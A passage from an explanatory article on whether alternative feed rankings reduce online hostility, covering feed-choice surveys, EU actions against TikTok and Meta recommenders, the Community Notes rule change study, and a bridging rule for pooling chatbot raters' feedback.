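There is little evidence of how many people would use these options. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for researchers to study how often users switch, and Fabbri leaves open whether they will. In the United States, 46 percent of adults say they prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 percent prefer chronological ones. If people act on these preferences, those who see the most ranked content will be among the least likely to switch.

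What people say in a survey may not predict what they do in an app. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed before it began, but X made that feed easy to choose, and the participants may not represent X's users. Other optional tools can be far less popular. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) reports that safety features at Meta and TikTok, such as tools for managing screen time, often had adoption rates below 2 percent among minors. Choosing a feed takes less self-denial than limiting screen time, so these figures may understate how many people would switch feeds.

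Removing profiling also doesn't necessarily make a feed less hostile. A platform could seemingly comply with Article 38 by showing everyone the posts with the most reactions, since this uses no data about the viewer. When Burton and colleagues tested such a ranking, participants rated its posts as less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed. A chronological feed avoids this problem, but it did not reduce affective polarization in Meta's 2020 experiments.

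The Commission has begun to challenge the default feeds too. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender breaches the Act through a "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) explains that the feed shows people more and more of what seems to interest them, even content about mental health problems, and that the Commission wants fundamental changes. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*). The TikTok finding isn't specifically about political hostility, but a remedy for the feed's narrowing could affect that too.

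### Changing what the next model learns

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension changed what people saw, while the platforms' own models kept predicting engagement. If a platform adopted one of these rankings, its next model would learn from people's reactions to the new feed. Researchers can rarely observe this process, but they can in Community Notes because X published the ratings from before and after it changed the rule.

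Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before the change and the seven months after it. Before the change, the estimated positions of both contributors and notes formed two distinct camps. Afterwards, the camps gradually became less distinct. A measure of how neatly the network of contributors split into two opposing groups also fell, from 0.74 to 0.65. The results were similar among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the shift.

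However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent. Contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match each note's eventual outcome, and Bertani and colleagues suggest that this is easier to do by rejecting a note for an obvious flaw than by checking the sources of a good one. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

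The new rule took effect on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Notes about the war may have divided American contributors less along party lines than notes about vaccines or elections. Because the study did not examine topics, it can't establish that the new rule caused the change. A response to the rule is plausible, though, because a message in the app told contributors that majority approval no longer decided which notes appeared.

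Developers could also change training, for example by penalizing unwanted shifts in users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues proposed, or by pooling feedback from different audiences of a language model. So far, the evidence for both methods comes from simulated users.

Pooling still gives the largest group the most influence, which a bridging rule could address. Suppose that 90 percent of a chatbot's raters are Democrats and the rest are Republicans. All the Democrats and none of the Republicans approve of one answer about gun control, while 60 percent of each party approve of another. The first answer has the higher average approval, at 90 percent to 60. A bridging rule that ranks answers by the lower of the two parties' approval rates would rank the second answer higher, at 60 percent to 0. The second answer might be a fair account of both positions, or it might be so vague that nobody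 can object to it, so developers would have to check its accuracy and usefulness separately.
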